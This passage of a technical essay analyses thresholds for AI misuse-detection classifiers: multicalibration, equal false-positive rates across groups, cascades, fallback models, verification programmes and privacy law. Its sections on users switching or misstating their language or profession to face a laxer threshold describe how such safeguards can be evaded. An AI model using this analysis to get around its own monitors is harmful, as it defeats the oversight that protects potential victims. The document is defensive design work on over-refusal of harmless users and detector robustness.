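Multicalibration needs enough harmful requests in each group to estimate how common they are. If 0.1% of requests are misuse, 100,000 randomly chosen requests contain about 100 harmful ones. If 0.5% of the 100,000 requests are in Swahili and misuse is equally common there, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 Swahili requests are harmful. Dividing those requests by score leaves even less data for each estimate. Setting a separate Swahili threshold for a 1% FPR needs only 99 benign Swahili requests and no harmful ones.

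The tolerance, α, also has to be much smaller than usual. With a tolerance of 0.01, a detector that gave every request a probability of zero would count as multicalibrated if no group had a base rate above 1%. A smaller tolerance requires more labelled examples. In the guarantee proved by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the number of examples grows with 1/α^5.5, so halving the tolerance multiplies that number by about 45. This is a worst-case bound, and actual requirements may be much lower.

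*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration algorithm that Meta uses in hundreds of production models. An operator lists features, such as a user's age and country, instead of defining groups. The algorithm then trains decision trees on these features and the model's current prediction to find regions where the predictions are wrong. It corrects the predictions and repeats the process, stopping when another round would increase the error on separate validation data.

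The trees can easily overfit where scores are very low. If a region happens to contain only negative examples, a tree can improve its fit by predicting a probability close to zero, even if some future cases there will be positive. Requiring a minimum number of examples doesn't prevent this. Tax and colleagues instead require a minimum value for the sum of f × (1 − f), where f is each example's predicted probability. A thousand examples with a probability of 50% add up to 250, while a thousand with a probability of 0.1% add up to about 1. The rule therefore requires far more examples where positive cases are rare.

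In Meta's live tests of 27 models, MCGrad did significantly better on 24 than Platt scaling, a standard calibration method that ignores groups. Across more than 120 models on another platform, MCGrad reduced calibration error for 86.0% and improved a measure of precision and recall for 76.7%. These results show that multicalibration can work at a large scale, but they don't include FPRs by group.

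An operator can find more examples of harmful requests by labelling every high-scoring request but only a random sample of low-scoring ones. If the sample includes 1 in 100 low-scoring requests, each harmful request found there has to count as 100, so a few examples can change the estimates greatly. Cheaper, less reliable ("weak") labels may also help. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) used several datasets, including online comments, to test corrections that use only weak labels. The corrections were especially useful for models trained on weak labels, which were less well calibrated to begin with.

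Developers often add attacks to a detector's training or calibration data to make up for their rarity, but this changes the base rate. If the requests within each class otherwise resemble real traffic, the operator can correct the scores with

real odds = calibrated odds × (real base-rate odds / base-rate odds in the calibration set)

where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. Suppose half the calibration requests in each group are harmful. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in that data, but a probability of only 0.9% in a group with a real base rate of 0.1%, and 15.5% in a group with a base rate of 2%.

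Leaving the scores uncorrected can make FPRs more equal. Every group in this calibration set has the same base rate, so the scores reflect how suspicious each request is but not how common misuse is in its group. With uncorrected scores, the group with more misuse in the earlier table would have the same FPR as the main traffic. However, the overlapping group would still have a higher FPR, and the scores would no longer be probabilities of misuse.

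Calibrating on data with the wrong base rate can be worse than not calibrating. Fedorova and colleagues calibrated scores on one benchmark and evaluated them on another. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of those in PopQA, a collection of factual questions. Ordinary calibration on PopQA worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.439. Calibration with PopQA's topic groups gave 0.432, and adding reasoning groups lowered it to 0.269, which was still worse than without calibration. The benchmarks also contain different kinds of questions, so the base rate may not explain the whole effect.

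Correcting for the base rate requires estimating it for every group. A random sample of 10,000 requests from a group with a base rate of 0.1% would contain about ten harmful ones. Even with perfect labels, finding ten would only show that the base rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%, and the corrected odds for every request in the group would be just as uncertain.

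## What separate thresholds do to the overall catch rate

Giving each group its own threshold changes how much misuse the detector catches in total. If the groups differ only in that one group's scores are too high, separate thresholds that equalise false-positive rates (FPRs) can catch more misuse with the same number of false positives. If the detector distinguishes misuse from legitimate use better in one group, or misuse is more common in one, thresholds that equalise FPRs usually catch less misuse than the best thresholds with unequal FPRs.

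### The rule that catches the most misuse

Suppose an operator accepts an overall FPR of 1% and wants to catch as much misuse as possible. Lowering one group's threshold slightly catches a little more misuse and flags a few more benign requests. How many of each depends on four quantities:

- w, the group's share of all benign traffic
- v, the group's share of all harmful traffic
- b(t), the density of the group's benign scores at the threshold t
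- h(t), the density of its harmful scores there

Lowering the threshold by a tiny amount δ adds v × h(t) × δ to the overall catch rate and w × b(t) × δ to the overall FPR. Each unit of FPR therefore buys

(v / w) × (h(t) / b(t))

units of catch rate. If this ratio is 10 in one group and 2 in another, the operator can lower the first threshold and raise the second so that the overall FPR stays the same and the catch rate rises. Such trades stop paying only when the ratios are equal:

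(v₁ / w₁) × (h₁(t₁) / b₁(t₁)) = (v₂ / w₂) × (h₂(t₂) / b₂(t₂))

This assumes that within each group a higher score always means a higher chance of misuse. The rule is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical tests. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) uses a generalised version of the lemma to find the best classifiers under group fairness constraints.

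Multiplying the ratio by the overall odds of misuse gives the odds that a request from that group with exactly that score is harmful. Equal ratios therefore mean equal probabilities, so the best set of thresholds is equivalent to a single threshold on the true probability of harm. The groups' FPRs generally differ under this rule.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proved a matching result for judges deciding which defendants to detain before trial. Detaining everyone above a single risk threshold prevents as much violent crime as possible for a given number of detentions. If FPRs must be equal across groups, the best rule generally uses a different threshold for each group.

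### Two worked examples

In both examples, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, group 1 sends 90% of benign traffic and group 2 sends 10%, and the overall FPR is 1%.

In example A, the detector separates harmful from benign use equally well in both groups, but it scores everything in group 2 one unit too high. In group 1, benign scores average 0 and harmful scores average 3. In group 2, the averages are 1 and 4. Group 1 sends 90% of the misuse.

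In example B, benign scores average 0 in both groups. Harmful scores average 4 in group 1 and 2 in group 2, and each group sends half of the misuse.

| Example and thresholds | FPR, group 1 | FPR, group 2 | Catch rate, group 1 | Catch rate, group 2 | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, global (2.59) | 0.5% | 5.6% | 66% | 92% | 69% |
| A, separate (2.33 and 3.33) | 1% | 1% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
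| B, equal FPRs (2.33 for both) | 1% | 1% | 95% | 37% | 66% |
| B, best (2.77 and 1.44) | 0.3% | 7.5% | 89% | 71% | 80% |

Equalising FPRs helps in example A. Under the global threshold, the odds that a barely flagged request is harmful are about 20 times as high in group 1 as in group 2. Separate thresholds that equalise FPRs remove this difference, so they are also the best possible thresholds. However, the detector then catches 75% of group 2's misuse, down from 92%.

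In example B, the overall catch rate is 14 percentage points lower with equal FPRs than with the best thresholds. Suppose the service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. With equal FPRs, lowering the threshold slightly would add about 490 false positives for each extra harmful request caught in group 1, but only 14 in group 2. At the best thresholds, it would add about 83 in either group. The detector then catches 14 more harmful requests with the same total of 999 false positives, but about 650 of those false positives move from group 1 to harmless users in group 2.

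Example B combines differences in separation and in how common misuse is. The next table varies both, again with an overall FPR of 1%.

| Separation in groups 1 and 2 | Group 2's share of misuse | Overall catch rate, equal FPRs | Overall catch rate, best thresholds | FPRs at the best thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 50% | 66% | 80% | 0.3% and 7.5% |
| 4 and 2 | 10% | 89% | 90% | 0.8% and 3.2% |
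| 3 and 3 | 50% | 75% | 80% | 0.7% and 4.0% |
| 3 and 3 | 10% | 75% | 75% | 1% and 1% |

Equalizing FPRs across groups lowers the overall catch rate substantially when much of the misuse comes from a group in which the detector separates misuse from legitimate use poorly. If a small group sends little of the misuse, poor separation there has little effect on the total.

An operator also has to know each group's share of the misuse to set the best thresholds, but not to set equal-FPR ones. If group 2 sends 10% of the misuse but the operator assumes 50%, the thresholds from example B catch 87% of all misuse and give group 2 an FPR of 7.5%. Equal-FPR thresholds would catch 89% and give group 2 a lower FPR.

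### Allowing a limited gap

An operator can also set a maximum difference between the groups' FPRs. In example B, the first few points of difference provide most of the gain in the overall catch rate. Allowing a gap of 1 percentage point raises the rate from 66% to 71%. A gap of 3 points gives 76%, and a gap of 5 points gives 79%, nearly the 80% that the best thresholds achieve with a gap of about 7.

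*Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2023) develops a method of this kind for bank loans. It limits the share of bad borrowers a bank accepts and the gap between two groups in the share of good borrowers refused, then keeps the overall share of good borrowers refused as low as possible. A misuse detector built this way would have a minimum catch rate, a cap on the FPR gap, and the lowest overall FPR that those limits allow.

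Fan and colleagues set limits on error rates because they think a bank can justify a limit more easily than an exact cost for each kind of mistake. But a limit still implies a trade-off between false positives and missed harmful requests. With the traffic in example B, an overall FPR of 1% means accepting about 83 false positives to catch one more harmful request. An operator could check whether that trade-off seems reasonable before setting the limit.

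### What to equalise

Researchers disagree about whether fairness requires equal FPRs, equal rates of both false positives and false negatives, or the same standard of risk for everyone. In example A, one pair of thresholds satisfies all three requirements. In example B, the three requirements lead to overall catch rates of 66%, 37% and 80%, respectively.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the first two. Its "equal opportunity" criterion requires that people who deserve a good outcome have the same chance of getting it in every group. For a misuse detector, the good outcome is an answer and harmless users deserve it, so equal opportunity means equal FPRs.

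They argue that this gives companies the right incentives. Without such a rule, a company that can't tell good cases from bad in a small group may simply treat the whole group badly. With the rule, the company's own results suffer when its classifier is uncertain, so it has a reason to improve the classifier. Example B supports this. If better training raised group 2's separation from 2 to 3, the overall catch rate would rise by 19 points under equal FPRs but by only 12 under the best thresholds. The catch rate lost by requiring equal FPRs would therefore fall from 14 points to 7.

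*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) replies that a high FPR doesn't show that the classifier has poor information about a group. In data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, the FPR was much higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, although the AUROC was also slightly higher (0.76 compared with 0.75). Throwing away information about Black defendants until their AUROC fell to 0.57, barely better than chance, was enough to equalise the FPRs. In the third row of the table above, the FPRs also differ although the detector works equally well in both groups.

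A group's FPR also depends on the mix of harmless requests in the group. Suppose a detector flags 250 of 1,000 harmless security requests. If the operator adds 4,000 harmless password-reset questions to the group and the detector flags none of them, the group's FPR falls from 25% to 5%, but the detector still flags the same 250 requests. Corbett-Davies and Goel make this point with a hypothetical police crackdown on minor drug offences, which lowers the FPR by adding low-risk defendants.

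The incentive argument also weakens when missed misuse mainly harms other people. A lender that misjudges borrowers loses its own money, whereas an AI company that misses a cyberattack loses some reputation and the victims suffer most of the damage.

Hardt and colleagues' stricter requirement, "equalized odds", makes both the FPR and the catch rate equal across groups. The detector can then perform only as well in every group as it does in the worst one, however small that group is, which gives the operator a strong reason to improve separation there. But it also means catching less misuse in the other groups. In example B, the detector can catch only 37% of misuse in group 2 at an FPR of 1%, so it must catch only 37% in group 1, where it could catch 95%. The operator could achieve this by raising group 1's threshold to 4.34 and flagging a random 1% of the remaining requests, but this would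 help nobody in group 2.

Hardt and colleagues measured these costs for a hypothetical lender, using about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. The lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single threshold for all racial groups, 92.8% under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalized odds. It earned 69.8% when required to approve the same share of every group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single threshold on the best available estimate of risk, so that equally risky people get the same treatment. They call FPRs "infra-marginal" because these rates average over everyone above the threshold and are a poor guide to the standard that a borderline person faces. In one of their examples, society's preferred threshold for detention is a 25% risk of violent crime. The best way to equalise FPRs would be to detain Black defendants above a 17% risk and white defendants above 31%. In example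 B with 0.1% misuse, equal FPRs would mean flagging a group 1 request if its probability of harm exceeded 0.2%, but a group 2 request only if it exceeded 6.6%.

Using the same county's data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of equal FPRs if judges detained 30% of defendants. Released defendants would commit about 7% more violent crime than under a single threshold, and 14% of those detained would be people whom judges would release under the single threshold. But under that single threshold, judges would detain 32% of the Black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14% of the white ones.

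Corbett-Davies and Goel add that equal FPRs can harm both groups, because one faces too strict a threshold and the other's community suffers from one that is too lenient. This argument assumes that most crime affects the offender's own community, so it applies less well to AI misuse, whose victims may have nothing in common with the people who send similar requests.

The case for a single threshold also depends on accurate estimates of risk, and Corbett-Davies and Goel consider biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to getting them. If an operator finds misuse mainly by investigating flagged requests, it will find more in the groups it already flags most. Those groups will then appear riskier, and the detector will flag them even more. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same loop in police departments that send officers to places where they recorded crime before.

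They also accept different thresholds when mistakes harm some people more than others, as when a court detains a single parent. A hospital's security team that loses access during an attack probably suffers more than a student who has to rephrase a question. Google DeepMind did the opposite with its cyberattack probes, giving false positives on security requests much less weight than those on ordinary traffic.

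Error rates alone can't settle the dispute. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations with identical statistics for group, score and outcome. In the first, the score uses something like the language a person speaks at home, which predicts the outcome only by revealing the person's group. In the second, it uses something like income, which directly affects the outcome and happens to differ between groups. A detector that gives Tamil requests high scores could have the same error rates in either situation, so its operator would have to examine what it responds to.

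For misuse detectors, the cause of the unequal FPRs seems a better guide to setting thresholds than any one of these requirements. If a group's scores are merely shifted, separate thresholds are fairer and catch more misuse. If the detector separates misuse from harmless requests poorly in a group, equal FPRs protect harmless users while the company improves it, and the table suggests that this lowers the overall catch rate only slightly unless the group sends much of the misuse. If misuse is more common in a group, equal FPRs hold equally suspicious requests to different standards, and capping the gap between FPRs may be more defensible. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) shows that, within a margin of error, more accurate classifiers come closer to holding everyone to a single standard of risk. Better detection therefore reduces the conflict between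 these requirements, as retraining did for some harmless biology requests to Claude Fable 5.

### Experiments with prediction sets

Some experiments appear to show that equal error rates can make outcomes less fair. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested conformal prediction as a decision aid for people. A model gave participants a set of possible answers that should include the correct one 90% of the time, and participants then chose an answer.

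The team recruited 600 people to identify occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. Some got no help. Others got sets made with one global threshold, separate thresholds for each age group or gender, or a third method that controlled the average set size. Each person answered 50 questions.

The table compares global and separate thresholds. The coverage gap is the largest difference between groups in how often the set included the correct answer, and the size gap is the largest difference in the average number of answers per set. The last columns show how much more the sets improved the odds of a correct answer for the group they helped most than for the group they helped least.

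| Task | Coverage gap, global | Coverage gap, separate | Size gap, global | Size gap, separate | Unequal benefit, global | Unequal benefit, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 points | 2.6 points | 0.75 | 3.16 | 26% | 51% |
| Biographies | 2.7 points | 0.0 points | 0.03 | 0.43 | 12% | 33% |
| Voices | 3.9 points | 0.6 points | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1% | 28% |

Separate thresholds nearly equalised coverage across groups but made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. The model was less accurate for some groups, so it had to list more answers to reach 90% coverage for them, and longer lists are less useful. For photographs of older people, participants who saw these lists had slightly lower odds of answering correctly than those who got no help. Several results for individual groups were not statistically significant, but the direction was the same in every task.

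In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with language models instead of people. Separate thresholds again made benefits more unequal in all three tasks, but the increases differed considerably in size from those in the human results. For biographies, inequality rose only from 6.9% to 8.1%, compared with a rise from 12% to 33% among people. After adding a fourth task, predicting incomes, Liu and colleagues found that benefits tended to be more equal under methods with more equal set sizes and less equal under methods with more equal coverage. Each trend rests on only five methods per task. They recommend aiming for equal set sizes and avoiding thresholds based on demographic groups.

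This advice doesn't transfer directly to misuse detectors. Coverage describes the help a person receives before making a decision, and the benefit depends on how they use it. When a detector automatically refuses flagged requests, a false positive means a harmless user is refused, so equal FPRs do mean that harmless users in each group are refused equally often. But in a group with poor separation, equalising one error rate has a drawback in both cases, because prediction sets get longer and detectors catch less misuse.

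The resemblance is closer when a detector sends uncertain requests to a human reviewer. In the first section's overlapping group, meeting both a 1% FPR and a 95% catch rate required two thresholds, and 35% of benign requests fell between them. In the main traffic, a single threshold comes very close to both targets, so almost no requests need review. Both groups could have the same guaranteed error rates, yet about a third of benign requests in the overlapping group would have to wait for a reviewer, and their outcomes would depend on the reviewer's accuracy.

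### Second-stage checks

A second detector can reduce false positives without losing as much misuse as a higher threshold would. The first detector uses a low threshold and passes everything it flags to a slower, more accurate one, which makes the final decision. Then

final FPR = first-stage FPR × share of the benign requests it receives that the second stage flags

final catch rate = first-stage catch rate × share of the harmful requests it receives that the second stage flags

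In example B, suppose the operator lowers group 2's first-stage threshold to 0.84, which flags 20% of its benign requests and 88% of its misuse. If the second stage flags 5% of the benign requests and 90% of the harmful ones it receives, group 2's final FPR is 1% and its catch rate is 79%, up from 37%. With group 1 unchanged, the overall catch rate is 87%, compared with 80% from the best unequal thresholds, and both groups have an FPR of 1%. The second stage processes only 2% of all benign traffic.

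The result depends on how the second stage performs on the requests it receives. The first detector has already wrongly flagged the benign ones, and the second may do so for the same reasons. If it flagged half of them in this example instead of 5%, group 2's FPR would be 10%. An operator should therefore test the second stage on requests that the first has flagged, separately for each group.

In the cascades that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, only the requests on which the probe is uncertain go to the language model. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about one fiftieth as much as using Flash alone. Past a certain point, sending more requests to the language model increased the error.

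In this design, the second stage also receives some requests that a single threshold would not have flagged, so it can add false positives as well as remove them. If the second stage can only overturn flags, it can't raise any group's false-positive rate above the first stage's.

### Milder responses to a flag

The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. If C is the cost of stopping a harmless request and B is the benefit of stopping a harmful one, stopping a request is worthwhile when

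odds of harm > C / B

Corbett-Davies and Goel derive this rule for detention. They also point out, as do Corbett-Davies and colleagues, that a court may have alternatives, such as supervising defendants outside jail. An AI company could fall back to a weaker model instead of refusing.

Suppose refusing a harmless request does 1 unit of damage and refusing a harmful one prevents 99 units. The operator should then refuse requests with a probability of harm above 1%. Now suppose the operator can also use a fallback, which does a tenth as much damage to harmless users as a refusal and prevents 80% as much damage from harmful requests. The operator should then answer normally when the probability of harm is below about 0.13%, use the fallback up to about 4.3%, and refuse only above that. The table shows the effect on group 2 in example B if 0.1% of all traffic is harmful.

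| Policy | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests sent to fallback | Cost per 100 harmless requests | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8 | 74% |
| Fallback and refusal | 1.8% | 36% | 5.4 | 86% |

The share of harmless requests flagged rises from 9% to 38%, but harmless users are better off on average and the system prevents more harm. Equal false-positive rates are therefore a poor target when groups get different responses, because the rate counts a fallback the same as a refusal. Group 2 still bears a far larger burden than group 1, whose burden falls from 0.3 to 0.2 per 100 harmless requests.

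These numbers depend on the assumption that falling back to a weaker model takes little value from an answer and prevents most of the harm. A long agent run that stays on the weaker model after one false positive may lose much more than a tenth of an answer's value. A weaker model can also help an attacker, as one did in the tests of Claude Fable 5.1.

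## Deciding who belongs to which group when people can choose or misstate it

Separate thresholds work as intended only if the operator knows which group each request belongs to. An operator may infer the group from the text, ask the user, look up which product the user is on, or check documents. People can change some of this information very easily, and anyone who wants to misuse a model has a reason to pick the group in which the detector misses misuse most often.

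### How an operator learns someone's group

Software can estimate a request's language and subject from the text. Language is hard to identify when a message is short, mixes languages, or is in a language that closely resembles another, as Indonesian does Malay. Subject is even harder to identify because a request may not have a single correct one. A question about antibiotic doses could count as medicine, biology or chemistry. A subject classifier also uses the same text as the misuse detector, so the two may misclassify the same requests. A user can change either label by writing differently, but this usually changes the detector's score too.

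Operators normally know a user's profession only if the user states it. Most nurses don't mention their job when asking a question, so a group of self-declared nurses would leave out most real ones. It could also include people who aren't nurses, since a false claim takes one sentence. Such claims are useful evidence only while users have little to gain from lying. Suppose 20% of harmless security requests mention that the user is a professional, compared with 2% of harmful ones. The claim then divides the odds of misuse by ten. If the operator raises the flagging threshold for users who make the claim, and all harmful requests start to include it while the harmless share stays at 20%, the claim instead multiplies those odds by five.

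Admissions of bad intent are more believable, because people rarely gain by inventing them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which describes how vetted security professionals can have fewer requests blocked, prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from approved users.

An operator's own records almost always accurately show which product a request came through, but the product may be a poor guide to who the user is or what they want, and switching may take only a new account or subscription. People also join groups for unrelated reasons, such as price. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists. If an operator used a list of discounted accounts to set a threshold for scientists, anyone who had joined just for the price would affect it.

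The operator can verify membership by checking an identity document, a business registration or evidence of someone's work. A harmful user must then obtain convincing documents or access to an approved account, which is much harder than just claiming to belong to the group. The operator may still approve the wrong person, but its more common mistake will probably be rejecting people who belong to the group and can't prove it.

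### Honest mistakes in the labels

Wrong labels can undermine a threshold even if nobody lies. Mondrian conformal prediction's guarantee applies to the groups as the operator assigns them. If software identifies the language, the guarantee covers the requests that the software labels Swahili, which may differ from the requests actually written in Swahili.

Mislabelling especially affects groups defined by a rare language. Suppose 500 of 100,000 benign requests are in Swahili, and the software recognises 95% of them. It also mislabels 0.5% of the other 99,500 requests as Swahili. The "Swahili" group then contains 475 real Swahili requests and about 498 in other languages.

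If Swahili scores are one unit too high, as in the first section's shifted group, the correct threshold for a 1% FPR is 3.33, but calibrating on the mislabelled group gives about 3.07. The operator's dashboard would show an FPR of 1% for Swahili, while the real rate would be about 2.3%. The detector would flag 1.9% of the correctly labelled Swahili requests and 9.2% of the Swahili requests that the software missed, because those get the threshold for the main traffic.

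To discover this, the operator would need Swahili readers to label a sample of traffic, including requests the software assigned to other languages.

### The lowest catch rate

Writing in a different language changes the request itself, so the detector is likely to score it like other requests in that language. Falsely claiming a profession may change only the threshold. The table shows the effect of each on the two worked examples from the previous section. In every case, the overall FPR is 1% when everyone is in their true group.

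| Example and thresholds | Average catch rate, true groups | Lowest rate if users can really switch groups | Lowest rate if users can only misstate their group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, global | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| A, separate | 75% | 75% | 37% |
| B, equal FPRs | 66% | 37% | 37% |
| B, best average | 80% | 71% | 22% |

In example A, a harmful request from group 1 keeps its lower score whatever group the user claims to belong to. Applying group 2's threshold to it therefore cuts its chance of being caught from 75% to 37%. If about a fifth of group 1's harmful requests get group 2's threshold, the 6-point gain over the global threshold disappears.

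If harmful users in example B can actually join group 2, where separation is poor, equal-FPR thresholds catch only 37% of them, while the thresholds with the best average catch 71%. The ranking reverses when users misstate their group. Equal FPRs happen to require the same threshold in both groups, so a false claim has no effect and the rate in group 2 stays at 37%. The best-average thresholds are 2.77 for group 1 and 1.44 for group 2, so a harmful request from a group 2 user who claims to be in group 1 faces the higher threshold and is caught only 22% of the time.

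These figures assume that every harmful user knows which group to choose. If only a share s of them switch, and they are otherwise typical, then

catch rate = (1 − s) × average catch rate + s × lowest catch rate

If half of them switch in example B, the catch rate is 52% with equal FPRs and 76% with the best-average thresholds. In most cases the share who switch is probably well below 100%, because outsiders seldom know the thresholds and a model may give worse answers in the language where its detector is weakest.

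An operator who expects a lot of switching could instead maximise the lowest catch rate across groups. In example B, thresholds of 3.31 and 1.31 catch 76% of misuse in both groups, so harmful users gain nothing by switching. But because the detector performs worse on group 2, it then flags 9.6% of that group's harmless requests, compared with 0.05% of group 1's.

### Limiting what a false claim can gain

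An operator can cap the difference between the groups' thresholds. In example A, a full correction puts group 2's threshold one unit above group 1's. The next table shows the results with a cap of half a unit, again with an overall FPR of 1%.

| Difference between thresholds | Group 2's FPR | Average catch rate | Catch rate for group 1 misuse treated as group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 69% | 66% |
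| 0.5 | 2.8% | 74% | 54% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 75% | 37% |

Applying half the correction halves group 2's FPR and provides most of the improvement in the average catch rate, while people who falsely claim membership gain much less than they would from the full correction. Capping the correction this way seems sensible for groups that people can join just by saying so.

When membership is doubtful, the operator can also apply the lowest threshold among the groups the request might belong to. The earlier rule for overlapping groups does the opposite, using the highest threshold to protect harmless users. With the lowest threshold, people gain nothing by claiming a membership they can't prove, but honest people who can't prove theirs lose the correction. If the operator can confirm membership for 80% of group 2's harmless requests in example A, the group's FPR is 2.6% instead of 1%. If it can confirm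 only half, the FPR is 5.1%, close to the 5.6% under the global threshold.

Verification reduces doubt about who belongs to which group. It can also distinguish a penetration tester from an attacker when both send exactly the same request. No threshold can do this, because a detector that reads only the request can't stop one without stopping the other. Anthropic blocked penetration testing on Claude Fable 5 for this reason.

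### Verified access for security work

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers its Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Organisations | 75 |
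| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

Every tier still prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference. Approved users still face the classifiers, and Anthropic warns that these may block some allowed work while the company reduces false positives.

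The programme's lowest tier includes incident response and malware analysis, although Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 treats incident response and reverse engineering of malware as benign. The programme covers different models, but the tier seems to serve partly as a way to avoid false positives. Only people who apply benefit, so everyone else still faces the errors until the classifiers improve.

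Individuals need a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires more evidence. For example, an in-house team must show that its organisation has an established security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

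Several rules are meant to stop approved access from reaching people Anthropic hasn't checked. Someone who steals an approved user's credentials gets that user's permissions, so even Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, it will require phishing-resistant authentication and ban long-lived keys. Approval covers only independent bug-bounty research and work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to serve clients, and in a managed service those clients may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

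On some products, approval is a less reliable sign of what a user does. Administrators of Enterprise accounts assign access by role, but on Team plans access applies to every user, so an employee who does no security work would get the same relaxed safeguards as the security team.

### Verified access for biology

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. It addresses a gap that remained after Fable 5's classifier was retrained. Anthropic said after the August update that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

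The two programmes are separate. Approval for security work doesn't relax the biology safeguards, so a security engineer at a genomics company could still trigger the biology classifier.

OpenAI runs a programme for security work called Trusted Access for Cyber. For biology, its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service only to selected institutions. An institution must have a service agreement with OpenAI, which also considers its governance and safety, including its biosafety and security controls, before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A biologist who works independently, or whose university has no agreement with OpenAI, doesn't qualify even if the research is harmless.

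### People who can't get verified

Independent security researchers fare better under Anthropic's rules, but they can apply only for Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access as an individual. A tester who registers a company might qualify if it has recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Without that or a similar credential, a firm must be at least a year old and have at least two testers with offensive security certifications, which rules out a one-person business.

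People without a valid photo ID can't complete individual verification, and those on Claude's free plan can't apply. Certifications, conference talks and paid bug-bounty programmes are probably easier to get in rich countries, although Anthropic accepts several kinds of evidence.

Some organisations may be refused for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists as factors an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to give up access. A company defending hospitals could therefore be turned down because of where it is based. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

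Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand was slowing Red Team decisions. Two days is quick for planned work but slow for a hospital already under attack.

Verification can also raise the FPR for harmless users who remain unverified. Suppose a service receives 10,000 security requests, of which 10 are harmful, and verified users account for 6,000 of the harmless ones. The remaining 4,000 requests still include all 10 harmful ones, so the odds of misuse among them are 2.5 times as high as before. If harmful scores average 3 and harmless ones 0, recalculating the probabilities and keeping the same probability cutoff raises the FPR for unverified harmless users from 1% to about 2.2%, even though their requests haven't changed. The operator can avoid this by keeping the old score threshold for them,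 but must then accept a higher risk on each borderline request.

### Privacy and discrimination

Verification makes users give up some privacy to be interrupted less. By default, Anthropic's security programme requires data retention and allows people to review requests that automated systems flag. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. This can be a problem for security teams, whose prompts may describe flaws their organisation hasn't fixed yet. Customers already exempt from data retention can stay exempt, and Anthropic is developing a system to run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

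Inferring a person's group from their text avoids collecting documents, but it can be intrusive or wrong. A model already has to process a message's language to answer it, so an operator who uses that language to choose a threshold and then discards the label learns little new. Storing an inferred nationality or profession in someone's account is much more intrusive, and the person may never learn of a mistake. Language is also a poor guide to nationality, since Tamil speakers may be Indian, Sri Lankan, Singaporean or British. Tasawong and colleagues' results concern how detectors handle Tamil text, regardless of who wrote it.

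The legal position depends on the country and on what the operator infers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives extra protection to data that reveal racial or ethnic origin and to biometric data used to identify someone, which could cover matching a selfie to a passport photograph. Language, nationality and profession aren't on its list of protected categories. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data can fall into a protected category if they reveal the trait indirectly, so a profile that uses language to estimate ethnic origin could qualify.

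Discrimination law in many countries distinguishes between treating people differently because of a protected trait and applying a single rule that harms one group more. If a court treated language as a proxy for ethnic origin, separate thresholds for each language could raise the first concern, and a global threshold could raise the second. It probably matters whether the threshold for a language is raised or lowered. Raising it for Tamil to correct inflated scores gives harmless Tamil speakers the same access as everyone else. Lowering it because the operator believes that misuse is more common in Tamil penalizes them for other people's misuse.

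Operators need group labels to measure whether FPRs are unequal, so they can't avoid these questions by refusing to record groups. They can limit the intrusion by measuring FPRs on a separate sample of requests whose senders agreed to the labelling. Retraining the detector on harmless requests in Tamil, including hard negatives, also requires labelled examples, but the improved detector can then score new messages without anyone recording who sent them.
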